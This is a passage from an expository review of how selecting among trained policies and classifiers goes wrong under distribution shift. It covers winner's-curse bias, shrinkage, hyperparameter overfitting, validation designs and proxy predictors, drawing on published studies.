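With ρ = 0.6, the expected highest score among the 20 policies falls from 0.82 to about 0.78. If every policy succeeds on exactly the same tasks, ρ is 1 and picking the maximum adds no bias.

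A correlation of 0.6 is plausible, at least for image classifiers. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy of about 76%, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. Mania and colleagues argue that this similarity helps explain why researchers could reuse the same test images for years with little overfitting.

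Testing policies on the same tasks makes the comparison between them more reliable, but the winner's score still includes the shared error, c. In the example with ρ = 0.6, c has a standard deviation of 0.05. It averages out over many validation sets, but a developer usually has only one.

### Overfitting the selection score

Hyperparameter tuning can compare a very large number of candidates, some barely different from others. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that the tuning can then overfit just as training can. They created 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one using cross-validation, which scores a model on data left out of its training. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and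 then began to rise, as the tuning started to fit chance patterns in the sample.

They also compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has one setting for how sensitive it is to differences between examples, while the flexible version has a separate setting for every feature. The flexible version becomes equivalent to the simple one when all its settings are equal, so with perfect selection it could not do worse. But it had a significantly higher test error on most of the datasets and a significantly lower one on only one. On a heart-disease dataset, its error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version, even though it had the better selection score.

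Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a selection score. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate still works if every score is ten points too high, but it often fails if the scores are correct on average and vary a lot from sample to sample. In their experiments, enlarging the separate validation set from 64 to 256 examples brought the selected settings closer to the true optimum. More data from the same source was the right remedy because there was no distribution shift.

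### More validation tasks, same mistake

With a shift, more data from the same source can make the wrong choice more certain. Suppose policy A succeeds on 90% of validation tasks and 50% of test tasks, and policy B on 80% and 70%. The developer scores each on its own sample of validation tasks and selects the higher score. Using the normal approximation, the expected results are:

| Validation tasks per policy | Chance of choosing A | Winner's luck | Loss from shift | Selection regret |
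|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 0.024 | 0.352 | 0.168 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.003 | 0.393 | 0.195 |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

Once the developer has settled on A, overconfidence is 0.40 and selection regret is 0.20, and adding validation tasks will change neither. Regret is slightly lower with 25 tasks only because noise sometimes leads the developer to choose B.

The average loss from shift over the two policies is 0.25, but the selected policy loses 0.40. This is a second form of the optimizer's curse, and it does not depend on small samples. Validation performance is test performance plus a part that does not carry over to the test tasks, and choosing the maximum favours policies for which either part is large. Suppose that the two parts vary independently among 20 policies, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the developer knows every J_val exactly. The winner's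 J_val will be about 0.13 above average, but only half of that lead will remain on the test tasks.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found a similar problem in the assignment of refugees to cities. Analysts use a statistical model to choose an assignment rule, then use a model to predict how many more refugees will find work under it. In a simulation where no rule could do better than random assignment, the usual method still predicted gains of around 60%. The paper also gives constructed examples where the false gains persist even if analysts choose and evaluate the rule on separate data. In one of these, even unlimited data would not help, because the model is systematically wrong about the situations that the new rule creates. A developer who rechecks policy A on fresh validation tasks faces much the same problem.

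### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates. If true success rates have mean m and standard deviation s, and scores have standard error σ, the best estimate from a score Ĵ is

m + w(Ĵ − m), where w = s² / (s² + σ²).

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the mean. If m = 0.70 and s = 0.05, a score of 0.82 becomes 0.74 with 50 tasks (w = 0.37) and 0.80 with 500 tasks (w = 0.86). If all the policies are equally good, s is zero and every estimate is 0.70, which is correct.

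Shrinkage does not change the order of policies tested on the same number of tasks, so in that case it reduces overconfidence but not regret. It can change which policy is chosen when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a policy that scored 0.82 on 50 tasks has a shrunken estimate of 0.74, which is lower than the estimate of 0.79 for a policy that scored 0.80 on 500 tasks.

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the method, objected that it is not obvious which prior to use. The scores themselves can help in choosing a prior for the winner's luck. If the scores of 20 policies have a variance of 0.0067 and sampling error accounts for 0.0042 of it, the remaining 0.0025 estimates s². Hu and Tang used this approach on selection sets of 16 questions. With shrinkage, the winners' average lead over the other candidates was within 0.6 points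 of the truth; without it, the error was 5.0 points. Shrinkage could not remove the error that all candidates shared, so the average reported gain in a given setting was still wrong by up to 8.5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

None of this corrects the loss from shift. If A scores 0.90 on 500 validation tasks, the prior above reduces the estimate to 0.89, but A's test performance is 0.50. With more validation tasks, w approaches 1 and the estimate returns to 0.90, which is correct for A's performance on validation tasks. The prior describes only how validation performance varies between policies, and the scores contain no information about performance on other kinds of tasks.

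A prior can help if it also describes how scores change from training tasks to test tasks. Suppose the developer has tested earlier policies on both and found that scores fell by 0.25 on average. The predictions are then about 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B, and overconfidence about A falls from 0.40 to 0.15. But the developer still chooses A, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order, so regret is still 0.20. To choose B, the developer would need a reason to expect A's score to fall more than B's, such as a larger drop among earlier policies of A's type.

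### When a shift changes the order

Let d(π) = J_val(π) − J_test(π) be a policy's loss from shift. If A is ahead of B in validation, it stays ahead in the test as long as

d(A) − d(B) < J_val(A) − J_val(B).

In the example, A loses 0.30 more than B but leads by only 0.10, so the order reverses. If A had lost 0.40 and B 0.35, A would still have been the better choice, although the developer would have been just as overconfident about it. A shift causes regret only if it moves another candidate above the one with the best validation performance.

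Recht and colleagues found a large loss with almost no change of order. They built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But a classifier's new accuracy was close to a linear function of its old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The top classifier on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new ones, where the top classifier also scored 72.2%. Choosing by the old score would have given overconfidence of 10.7 points and regret of less than 0.1. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the new images being slightly harder, rather than to years of tuning on the old ones. One reason is that recent classifiers lost less than older ones, even though they had more opportunity to overfit.

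A higher score on the training distribution can also go with a lower score on the test distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained image classifiers on data where some labels were wrong and an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of a digit, was correlated with the label. This correlation was weaker in the test data. Classifiers that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on the test distribution when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on it when many were. On one of the two datasets, the positive relationship returned when training stopped before the classifiers had fitted all the wrong labels.

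The policies' ranking will probably stay the same if the test tasks are harder for all of them in much the same way. It may change if the policies succeed for different reasons and only some of those reasons still apply in the test tasks. For example, a mouse that runs to the corner where the cheese usually is can beat one that looks for the cheese, but only while the cheese stays there. Validation scores cannot show which situation applies, but even a small sample of test tasks may. With 25 test tasks for each policy, the developer would correctly prefer B to A about 93% of the time.

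## How do common tuning and validation practices mislead selection?

Much of the selection happens before anyone compares finished policies. Developers choose an algorithm, a network and a learning rate by trying them out, often in the same environment where they will report their results. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warned that this habit can lead to "environment overfitting", in which a learning algorithm is so specialised to the evaluation environment that it does badly in others it was meant for. In their extreme example, an "algorithm" that starts with the optimal policy for Mountain Car, a small benchmark about driving an underpowered car up a hill, would beat every algorithm that has to learn one.

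Reinforcement learning is especially prone to overfitting through repeated tuning because a simulator supplies unlimited data. The designer can keep trying new settings until little about the environment remains unknown. Fresh rollouts do not help, since they come from the same environment.

Whiteson and colleagues proposed tuning algorithms on some environments drawn from a distribution and testing them on new draws. In the open version, the designer knows the distribution. In the secret version, the designer sees only a fixed set of tuning environments, and a third party runs the test. The secret version also exposes designs that fit the stated distribution but not the real conditions it represents. On this view, an algorithm may be specialised for the environments where it will run.

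Whiteson and colleagues tried their method on altered versions of three small benchmarks, with noisy dynamics and rescaled observations. For each of three kinds of agent, they ran 3,024 configurations in 25 sampled environments and tested the best one in 100 new environments. An agent that adapted to the range of its observations did about as well as one that knew the range in advance, and much better than one with a fixed range wide enough for every environment. In a single environment, the designer could have looked up the range, and adapting would have brought no benefit. They chose a distribution of environments that favoured the adaptive agent, so the experiment shows that their method can detect such an advantage, not that adaptive agents are generally better.

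### Settings that fit the random seeds

Tuning can mislead even if the environment stays the same. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, compared automatic methods for choosing hyperparameters. Random search tries settings at random. DEHB tries many settings in short runs and continues the promising ones. PB2 trains a population of agents and adjusts their settings along the way. Each method had a budget of ten full training runs. Eimer and colleagues then retrained agents with the chosen settings on ten new random seeds. Lower scores are better here:

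| Task and algorithm | Tuning method | Score on the tuning seed | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, PPO | DEHB | 71 | 341 |
| | Random search | 78 | 137 |
| | PB2 | 305 | 354 |
| Pendulum, SAC | PB2 | 78 | 841 |
| | Random search | 89 | 168 |
| | DEHB | 112 | 151 |

On Pendulum, the ranking reversed completely on the new seeds. A developer who chose by the tuning score would have picked PB2's settings, with a selection regret of 690. The results varied a lot between repetitions, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact figures.

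Tuning on more seeds helped only sometimes. With three seeds instead of one, random search's score on new Acrobot seeds improved from 137 to 99 (lower is better), but DEHB's worsened from 341 to 381, and to 465 with five seeds. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder.

Here a setting, rather than a policy, failed to carry over. A developer can keep using the network from the lucky run, and its performance will not drop just because another run would have gone badly. The problem appears when someone retrains with the same setting or uses the score to decide which algorithm is better.

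Someone who keeps the same network must still choose a checkpoint. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found three rules in popular software libraries for choosing which policy to return: the last one, the one with the best recent training episodes, or the one with the best score on separate validation episodes. The rule based on training episodes can average over episodes from several successive policies, so its score may not measure any single policy. In PPO runs on seven control tasks, with 30 seeds each, common rules often returned policies that performed well below the best one reached during the run.

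Most papers on reinforcement learning for language models do not state their rule for choosing a checkpoint, according to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026). That study recomputed its results under three such rules. The main conclusions held, but several differences of less than one point changed direction.

### Too few environments

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often tuning leads researchers to rank algorithms wrongly. They ran four algorithms in six small control environments, with 250 runs for every hyperparameter setting, and treated the full results as the truth. They drew small samples from these results to simulate 10,000 studies.

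In simulated studies that tuned each algorithm separately in each environment, using three runs per setting ranked the algorithms incorrectly between 7% and 54% of the time, depending on the environment. With 30 runs, the error rate still reached 22% in one environment. With 100 runs, it was at most 1%.

Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing one setting for all the environments together. They also tested a cheaper practice, common in work on Atari games, of tuning on a few environments and reporting results on all of them:

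| Environments used for tuning | Runs per setting | Ranking over all six environments |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | Correct in about 40% of simulated studies |
| Two | 100 | Still highly variable |
| Three | 100 | Separated the two worst algorithms, but not the two best |
| Four | 100 | Separated the two worst algorithms, but not the two best |
| All six | 3 | Correct in all 10,000 |

Three runs in every environment gave a better ranking than 100 runs in four of them. More runs reduce the noise in each environment's score but provide no information about the environments left out. The perfect result in the last row came from tuning and testing on the same six environments, so it shows that the ranking was repeatable but not that it would hold in a seventh.

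Testing in a single environment can also misrepresent a problem that comes in many versions. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studied traffic lights, which researchers had often tested at only a few intersections. It used Salt Lake City data to model 164 intersections and weighted each by how common it was. The score was the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under a simple timetable, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement.

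IPPO, a version of PPO, scored 0.84 (lower is better) at the single intersection used for its reported result, but 1.7 over the 164 intersections, the worst of six methods. The two best methods, a tuned timetable and a rule-based controller called Max pressure, use no learning. Jayawardana and colleagues caution that this is evidence against the usual tests, not against using reinforcement learning for traffic lights.

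Each intersection had its own separately trained policy, so the score of 1.7 shows that a training method can work well in one version of a task and badly in others. It does not measure how well one policy transfers to new streets. Standard benchmarks had similar problems. Four learning methods all had perfect scores on the usual version of cartpole, a pole-balancing task, but their scores differed across 576 versions of it.

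Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained policies on 114 fixed datasets. Careful tuning often changed how the algorithms ranked, and different subsets of the benchmark gave conflicting rankings even when those subsets were as large as established test suites. Tuning on other datasets still produced default settings that transferred across datasets, which reduced the tuning a new dataset needed.

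### A worked case: allocating computing power

The best policy in training can keep its lead on different test tasks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, tested policies that decide how many copies of an online service to run. Running too few makes the service slow or causes errors, either of which counts as a violation, and running too many wastes money.

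They trained six algorithms, with five seeds each, on traffic that wandered at random between 30 and 250 requests per minute. They then ran the policies without further training on five other patterns: constant traffic, a regular wave, a steady rise, random bursts and a sudden tripling. For comparison, they included a standard rule-based controller that adds or removes copies to keep processor use near 70%. These are some of the results, with costs in thousandths of a dollar:

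| Policy | Violations, training traffic | Cost, training traffic | Violations, average of the other five | Cost, average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| PPO | 12.6 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Rule-based | 10.8 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| DDPG | 791.9 | 1.1 | 433.6 | 1.1 |

Some violation counts exceed the stated 240 steps per run, so only comparisons between them are informative.

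A developer who wanted the fewest violations would have chosen SAC based on the training traffic. SAC was also the best learned policy, or tied for best, on each of the other five patterns, so the selection regret was zero. However, SAC cost 18% more to run than PPO on average over those patterns, and 30% more during the sudden tripling. The developer would also have underestimated SAC's violations, which rose from 1.9 in training to 8.1 with random bursts and 18.9 with the sudden tripling.

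Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best algorithm on the training distribution is unlikely to remain the best after a shift. Their figures for SAC do not support this. For example, they rank SAC fourth on steadily rising traffic, but it had no violations there, so it tied for first.

The order of PPO and the rule-based controller did reverse. The rule-based controller had fewer violations and cost less on the training traffic, so a developer choosing between only these two would have picked it. With random bursts, it had 30.0 violations and PPO had 13.7, a selection regret of 16.3. When traffic suddenly tripled, the rule-based controller again had fewer violations, 15.0 to PPO's 19.1. The two were not clearly different on the training traffic, because PPO's violations there had a standard deviation of 12.8 between seeds.

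The choice of measure mattered more than the change in traffic. Selecting by cost alone picks DDPG, which learned to run a single copy of the service regardless of traffic and so left it overloaded.

### What four kinds of validation estimate

Suppose a developer has several policies trained on 200 mazes and must choose one for mazes of a different kind. There are four common ways to validate them, and each estimates something different:

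| Validation | What the average score estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds on training tasks | Performance on those same tasks | Memorised routes |
| Held-out tasks from the training distribution | Average performance over that distribution | Habits that work throughout it, such as running to the corner where the cheese usually is |
| Whole held-out environment families | Average performance over families like these | Changes that none of these families contains |
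| A few trials on real test tasks | Performance on the test distribution | Small differences between policies |

New seeds on the training tasks help separate a good policy from a lucky rollout. Retraining with each seed also shows how reliable a setting is, which was the issue in Eimer and colleagues' experiments. But the 200 mazes do not change, so a policy that has memorised them will still score well.

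Testing a policy on held-out mazes from the same generator can reveal whether it has memorised its training mazes, and the developer can generate as many held-out mazes as they want. This is the right design when the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

Of the four practices, only holding out whole task families tests a policy under a shift without using the test tasks. The score predicts test performance only if the held-out families resemble the test family in the ways that affect performance. In the robot-hand results that Wibowo and colleagues regrouped, for example, holding out recoloured scenes would have selected the wrong method for scenes with a moved camera.

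Held-out families are also usually few. Suppose the developer has F of them with n tasks in each. If the families are a random sample of those the policy might meet, the standard error of its average score is

√( s_F² / F + s_T² / (F n) ),

where s_F is the standard deviation of its performance between families and s_T the standard deviation between tasks within a family. With s_F = 0.2, s_T = 0.45, three families and 50 tasks in each, the standard error is 0.12. Using 500 tasks in each family leaves it at 0.12 after rounding. Using 12 families with 50 tasks each halves it to 0.06.

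Running a few trials on the real test tasks avoids having to judge whether validation tasks resemble them, but the scores are noisy. If two policies succeed on 80% and 70% of test tasks, 20 trials of each will rank them correctly about 77% of the time, and 100 trials about 95% of the time. Trials are even less informative when nearly every policy fails. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026), a study of robot policies, reports that many candidates had success rates near zero under visual changes and on new skills, which made them hard to tell apart.

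Real trials also have consequences that a simulator hides. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that ordinary tuning resets the environment for every setting and discards failed attempts. If an agent has to learn in deployment, its failures there count toward its performance.

### The selection rule can decide which method wins

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) directly compared three of these designs on image classification in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained classifiers on several "domains", such as photographs and cartoons, and tested them on a domain left out of training. They tried nine algorithms on seven datasets, with 20 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times.

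On Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the relationship between colour and label changes from one domain to another. Two of the algorithms were ERM, which simply minimises the average training error, and IRM, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every training domain. Their average test accuracies, in percent, depended on how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the settings:

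| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A whole training domain left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks almost 12 points better than empirical risk minimization (ERM) when settings are chosen using images from the test domain, but no better when they are chosen using held-out images from the training domains. IRM did produce some good classifiers, but there was no way to identify them from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that an algorithm for generalizing to new domains is incomplete without a method for selecting its settings. Any such method has to assume something about how the test data relate to the training data.

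Averaged over the seven datasets, ERM reached 67.0% with held-out images and 63.8% with held-out domains. This gap is weak evidence against holding out whole domains, because about four-fifths of it comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. With one reserved for testing and another for validation, each candidate could train on only one. On the other six datasets, the average difference was less than one point.

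Holding out each domain in turn also selects only a setting. The developer then retrains with that setting on all the training domains, so the final classifier has no validation score. The same applies to a reinforcement-learning policy retrained on every environment family after validation.

### Average or worst case?

Once a developer has scores on several families, there is more than one way to combine them. Suppose two policies have these success rates:

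| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Policy Q | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Selecting by average gives P, and selecting by worst case gives Q. If the test tasks come equally from the three families, P is better by about 0.02. If they all resemble family 3, choosing P gives a selection regret of 0.27.

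If w is the share of test tasks that resemble family 3, and the rest are split equally between the other two families, P succeeds at a rate of 0.95 − 0.5w and Q at 0.78 − 0.06w. P is better when w is below 0.39. With equal shares, w is 0.33, so a fairly small error in estimating the mix of test tasks can reverse the decision.

P's higher average is weak evidence that P is better than Q. P leads Q by 0.18 and 0.16 in two families and trails by 0.27 in the third. If these families are a sample from a larger population, the average lead of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.15. Running more tasks within the same three families would not reduce that error much.

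The worst score is easier to interpret. On any mixture of these three families, Q succeeds at least 72% of the time, while P's rate could be as low as 45%. This is useful when the developer doesn't know the mixture or when failures have serious consequences. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites earlier work in which choosing classifiers by average accuracy gave significantly worse results than choosing them by accuracy on the worst group. But a new family could be harder for Q than any of the three.

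A worst-case rule can also put too much weight on one family. Suppose the developer adds a fourth family, in which P succeeds 5% of the time and Q 4%. The rule now selects P because of a one-point difference in a family where both policies almost always fail. Patterson and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they selected settings by how well each performed in its worst environment. Cartpole was the worst environment for many of one algorithm's settings, so it largely determined the choice.

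One alternative is to measure how far each policy falls short of the best candidate in each family, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. P falls short of Q by up to 0.27, and Q falls short of P by up to 0.18, so this rule selects Q with or without the fourth family. Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied a related rule, minimax regret, to training.

If the families use different reward scales, even the average becomes hard to interpret. Multiplying the rewards in one family by ten can change which policy has the highest average without changing what the policies do. Whiteson and colleagues suggested counting how often each agent beats the others instead. When they combined their three benchmarks, the agent with the highest average score did significantly worse on this measure than the agent that did best on it. But counting wins ignores their size. P beats Q in two of the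 three families, so it would come out ahead however badly it did in the third.

### How held-out tasks wear out

A held-out set of tasks gives an unbiased score only while the policy does not depend on those tasks. Each time a developer uses the score to decide what to try next, the next policy depends on them a little more. This dependence adds to the upward bias that comes from taking the best of many scores.

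The mouse in the earlier example must choose left or right without seeing the cheese, so no policy can average more than 1/2 over new mazes. Suppose the validation set has 100 such mazes, each with its own wall colour, and the developer starts with a policy that has a fixed, randomly chosen side for each colour. The developer reverses the choice for one colour at a time and keeps each change that raises the validation score. After all 100 colours, the policy scores 1 on the validation set but still averages 1/2 on new mazes.

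If the developer had instead tested 100 unrelated policies of this kind and kept the best, its validation score would have been only about 0.63. Most of the inflation in the score came from using earlier scores to build new candidates. Few developers would edit a policy one maze at a time, but an automatic tuner that keeps modifying its best settings can have a similar effect without the developer intending it.

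A developer can draw new validation tasks from a generator for each round, but held-out environment families are harder to replace. If the developer changes the training method several times to improve the score on one family, that family has in effect been used for training, even if no policy was trained in it.

Limiting evaluations on the test domain slows overfitting to it. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected on the test domain, they allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations, one for each hyperparameter configuration, and did not use the test domain to choose checkpoints. They also mention adding random noise to each reported score, which makes it harder to fit the quirks of particular examples. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that without such limits, an algorithm with more hyperparameters has an advantage because it has more ways to fit the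 test data.

The usual safeguard is to separate selection from final evaluation. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend choosing hyperparameters first and then evaluating the chosen setting with new runs. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, and the same tuning budget for every method compared. These practices don't correct for a task shift that is missing from both the tuning set and the final evaluation set. The protection also ends if a developer sees a poor final score and goes back to tuning, because the final evaluation set then becomes another validation set.

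How quickly a held-out set becomes unreliable with reuse depends on its size and how it is used. Years of reuse did little harm to the ImageNet test set, but it has thousands of images. A developer who has only three held-out families and uses them all to choose between P and Q has none left to check the choice.

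## Can a policy's weights, errors or disagreements predict its test performance?

Developers can run out of held-out tasks, and trials in the real test conditions can be slow or dangerous. Researchers have therefore looked for proxies, which are quantities that a developer can compute before testing and use to predict or rank test performance. The properties of training environments that Liu and colleagues measured are proxies in a sense, but they can't distinguish between two policies trained in the same environment. To compare those policies, the developer needs a proxy computed from each policy itself, such as its weights, its errors on recorded demonstrations, or how much it disagrees with other policies.

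Policies with the same training score are hard to choose between. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Several copies of Aurora were trained to about the same average reward. In some copies, undesirable behaviour depended on the ratio between the largest and smallest recent values of one input, and in others it depended on the absolute size of those values. The copies could therefore act very differently on inputs outside the training set.

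### Reading the weights

Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained a neural network to predict an agent's score on unseen levels from the agent's weights alone. They first used PPO to train many agents with the same small three-layer architecture. Some agents learned to cross walled rooms in Minigrid, a family of grid mazes. Another 3,000 learned CoinRun, each training for 150,000 steps on 20 levels. Every agent then played unseen levels, 1,000 in Minigrid and 500 in CoinRun, and the predictor's target was the agent's average reward on them.

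They built two predictors. One is a convolutional network that treats the weights as if they were the pixels of an image. The other reads a few statistics for each layer, chosen from the mean, the variance, the smallest and largest weights and the quartiles. These are the Pearson correlations between predicted and measured scores, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line:

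| Predictor reads | Minigrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, as an image | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Statistics of each layer | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. In CoinRun, the better predictor accounts for about a third of the variation in test performance, so two agents with the same predicted score can still perform very differently.

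The Minigrid figures probably overstate how well the method works. Moulin and Elbers trained each Minigrid agent on a single maze because they wanted a wide range of scores, including agents that do not generalise at all. It is easier to tell a very poor agent from a good one than to rank two good ones. Moulin and Elbers also don't report how well the agents' training scores would have predicted the same results, and a developer would need that comparison before replacing training scores with this method.

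The predictor takes little compute to use, but building it takes a lot. In CoinRun, it meant testing 3,000 agents on 500 levels each, or 1.5 million test runs. A developer who can run that many tests could test the candidates directly. Building a predictor makes more sense if it will be used thousands of times, for example at every step of training. The predictor is also tied to one game. The useful statistics were different in Minigrid and CoinRun, and none of those selected for CoinRun came from the first layer.

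The more important limitation under a shift is that the predictor was trained on scores from other levels of the same game. If the coin is at the far right of every level, an agent that always runs right scores highly, and the predictor learns that such agents generalise well. Its predictions would not show that these agents can fail when the coin is moved. To predict those failures, the developer would have to measure many agents on levels with moved coins, and the predictor might still fail under a different kind of change.

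Moulin and Elbers also used the prediction as a training signal. If G(θ) is the predicted score for an agent with weights θ, their version of PPO minimises

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) − 0.5 · G(θ).

They kept the predictor fixed, since otherwise training could lower the loss by changing the predictor to give higher scores. However, training can still move the agent's weights to values for which the predictor is wrong. The predictor learned from weights that ordinary PPO produces, but gradient descent now searches for weights with high predicted scores, whether or not they improve test performance. For instance, if a layer's score rises with its largest weight, training can enlarge that one weight with little effect on what the agent does.

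The method still worked in Moulin and Elbers's experiments. They trained 30 agents with each version of PPO in each game and tested them on 1,000 unseen levels every 50,000 steps. The agents trained with the prediction scored higher on average throughout. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Moulin and Elbers tried several values for the coefficient and kept 0.5, which improved generalisation most. They were right to test on real levels, because once G is part of the loss, a high G is no longer independent evidence that an agent is good. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't also use G to choose among the finished agents.

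### Errors on demonstrations

For a robot policy trained by imitation, another possible proxy is its error on expert demonstrations held out from training. The developer shows the policy what the robot saw at each moment and measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, usually as the mean squared error (MSE). This requires no robot time, but the error is often a poor predictor of how many attempts will succeed.

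*Critical Interval MSE* explains why with the example of a gripper moving a bottle. To grasp the bottle, the gripper has to line up with its neck, and a small error makes the grasp fail. The gripper can then carry the bottle high or low. Carrying takes up most of the demonstration and allows many different actions, so errors there dominate the average even though they hardly affect success.

The proposed remedy has three parts. An AI model that can interpret video watches each demonstration and marks the critical intervals, where the robot handles an object, needs precision or could easily fail. The error calculation ignores everything else. Next, the policy's predictions go through the same smoothing that the robot would apply in use, such as averaging overlapping predictions for the same moment. Finally, the comparison allows small differences in timing, so that a policy that closes the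 gripper a fraction of a second early is not penalised. The error at one critical moment is

ℓ = min_P (1/|P|) Σ_{(p,q)∈P} ‖â_p − a_q‖²,

where â_p is the policy's smoothed action for step p, a_q is the expert's action at step q, and P is a way of pairing the two sequences in order, with p and q at most a few steps apart. The policy's score is the median of these errors.

The main test used 27 checkpoints of simulated robot policies, on a benchmark with 49 tasks. Because a lower error should go with a higher success rate, the ideal rank correlation is −1. Each measure selects the policy with the lowest error, and regret is in percentage points of success rate:

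| What varied | Policies | Plain error: correlation | Plain error: regret | Critical intervals: correlation | Critical intervals: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | 25.8 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | 9.2 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | 1.3 | −0.94 | 0 |
| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | 2.9 | −0.70 | 0 |
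| Vision-language model used | 4 | −0.40 | 0.8 | −1.00 | 0 |
| All checkpoints | 27 | −0.61 | 42.5 | −0.87 | 0 |

When the amount of training data varied, plain error ranked the policies almost exactly backwards, and adjusting it for the size of the actions didn't help. Restricting plain error to the critical intervals alone improved the overall correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, so the intervals account for most of the benefit.

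Each group has only three to six policies, but the chance of randomly picking the best one in all six groups is about 1 in 9,000. The −0.87 is probably slightly too good, because the chosen smoothing length and timing window were also the best in a sweep over the same checkpoints. Other reasonable settings still beat plain error.

The study then moved to test conditions that the policies had not trained on: objects outside the usual area, a new background and table texture, and five new tasks. "Scaled error" here is plain error adjusted for the size of the actions. Each cell gives the rank correlation and then the regret:

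| Proxy | New layout | New appearance | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | −0.77, 0 | −0.68, 12.5 | −0.36, 12.0 |
| Scaled error | −0.86, 0 | −0.63, 32.5 | −0.67, 0 |
| Critical intervals | −0.88, 0 | −0.66, 1.4 | −0.69, 12.0 |

These results are less useful when the shift is unknown, because the validation demonstrations also came from the shifted conditions. For a new table texture, someone had to demonstrate the tasks on that texture. The experiment therefore shows that a developer who has demonstrations from the test conditions can avoid some of the rollouts, but not that errors on demonstrations from the training conditions predict performance under a shift.

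The advantage was smaller on real robots. The study compared four policies at a time on four tasks, such as pouring water and folding a towel, once with new objects and once in new environments. Plain error identified the best policy in two of these eight comparisons, the average expected from guessing. The critical-interval version identified it in four. Results were less consistent for the two tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. When the robot had to unplug something in a new environment, both measures tended to rank the worse policies higher. A policy can have a large error because it has learned one person's style and the validation set contains another's.

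Measuring error against human demonstrations is a particular problem for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which aren't trained to act like the demonstrator. A policy that finds a faster route has a large error on every demonstration of the slow one. The metric also covers only the situations that the expert reached, not those that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

### Agreement between classifiers

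Another approach compares a policy with other policies instead of an expert. The best-known version comes from image classification. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often pairs of classifiers give the same label to an image. This doesn't require correct labels, so it could be measured on unlabelled images from a new distribution.

For each pair, they compared agreement on ordinary images with agreement on shifted ones. They transformed both with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. On many datasets, the pairs fell close to a straight line:

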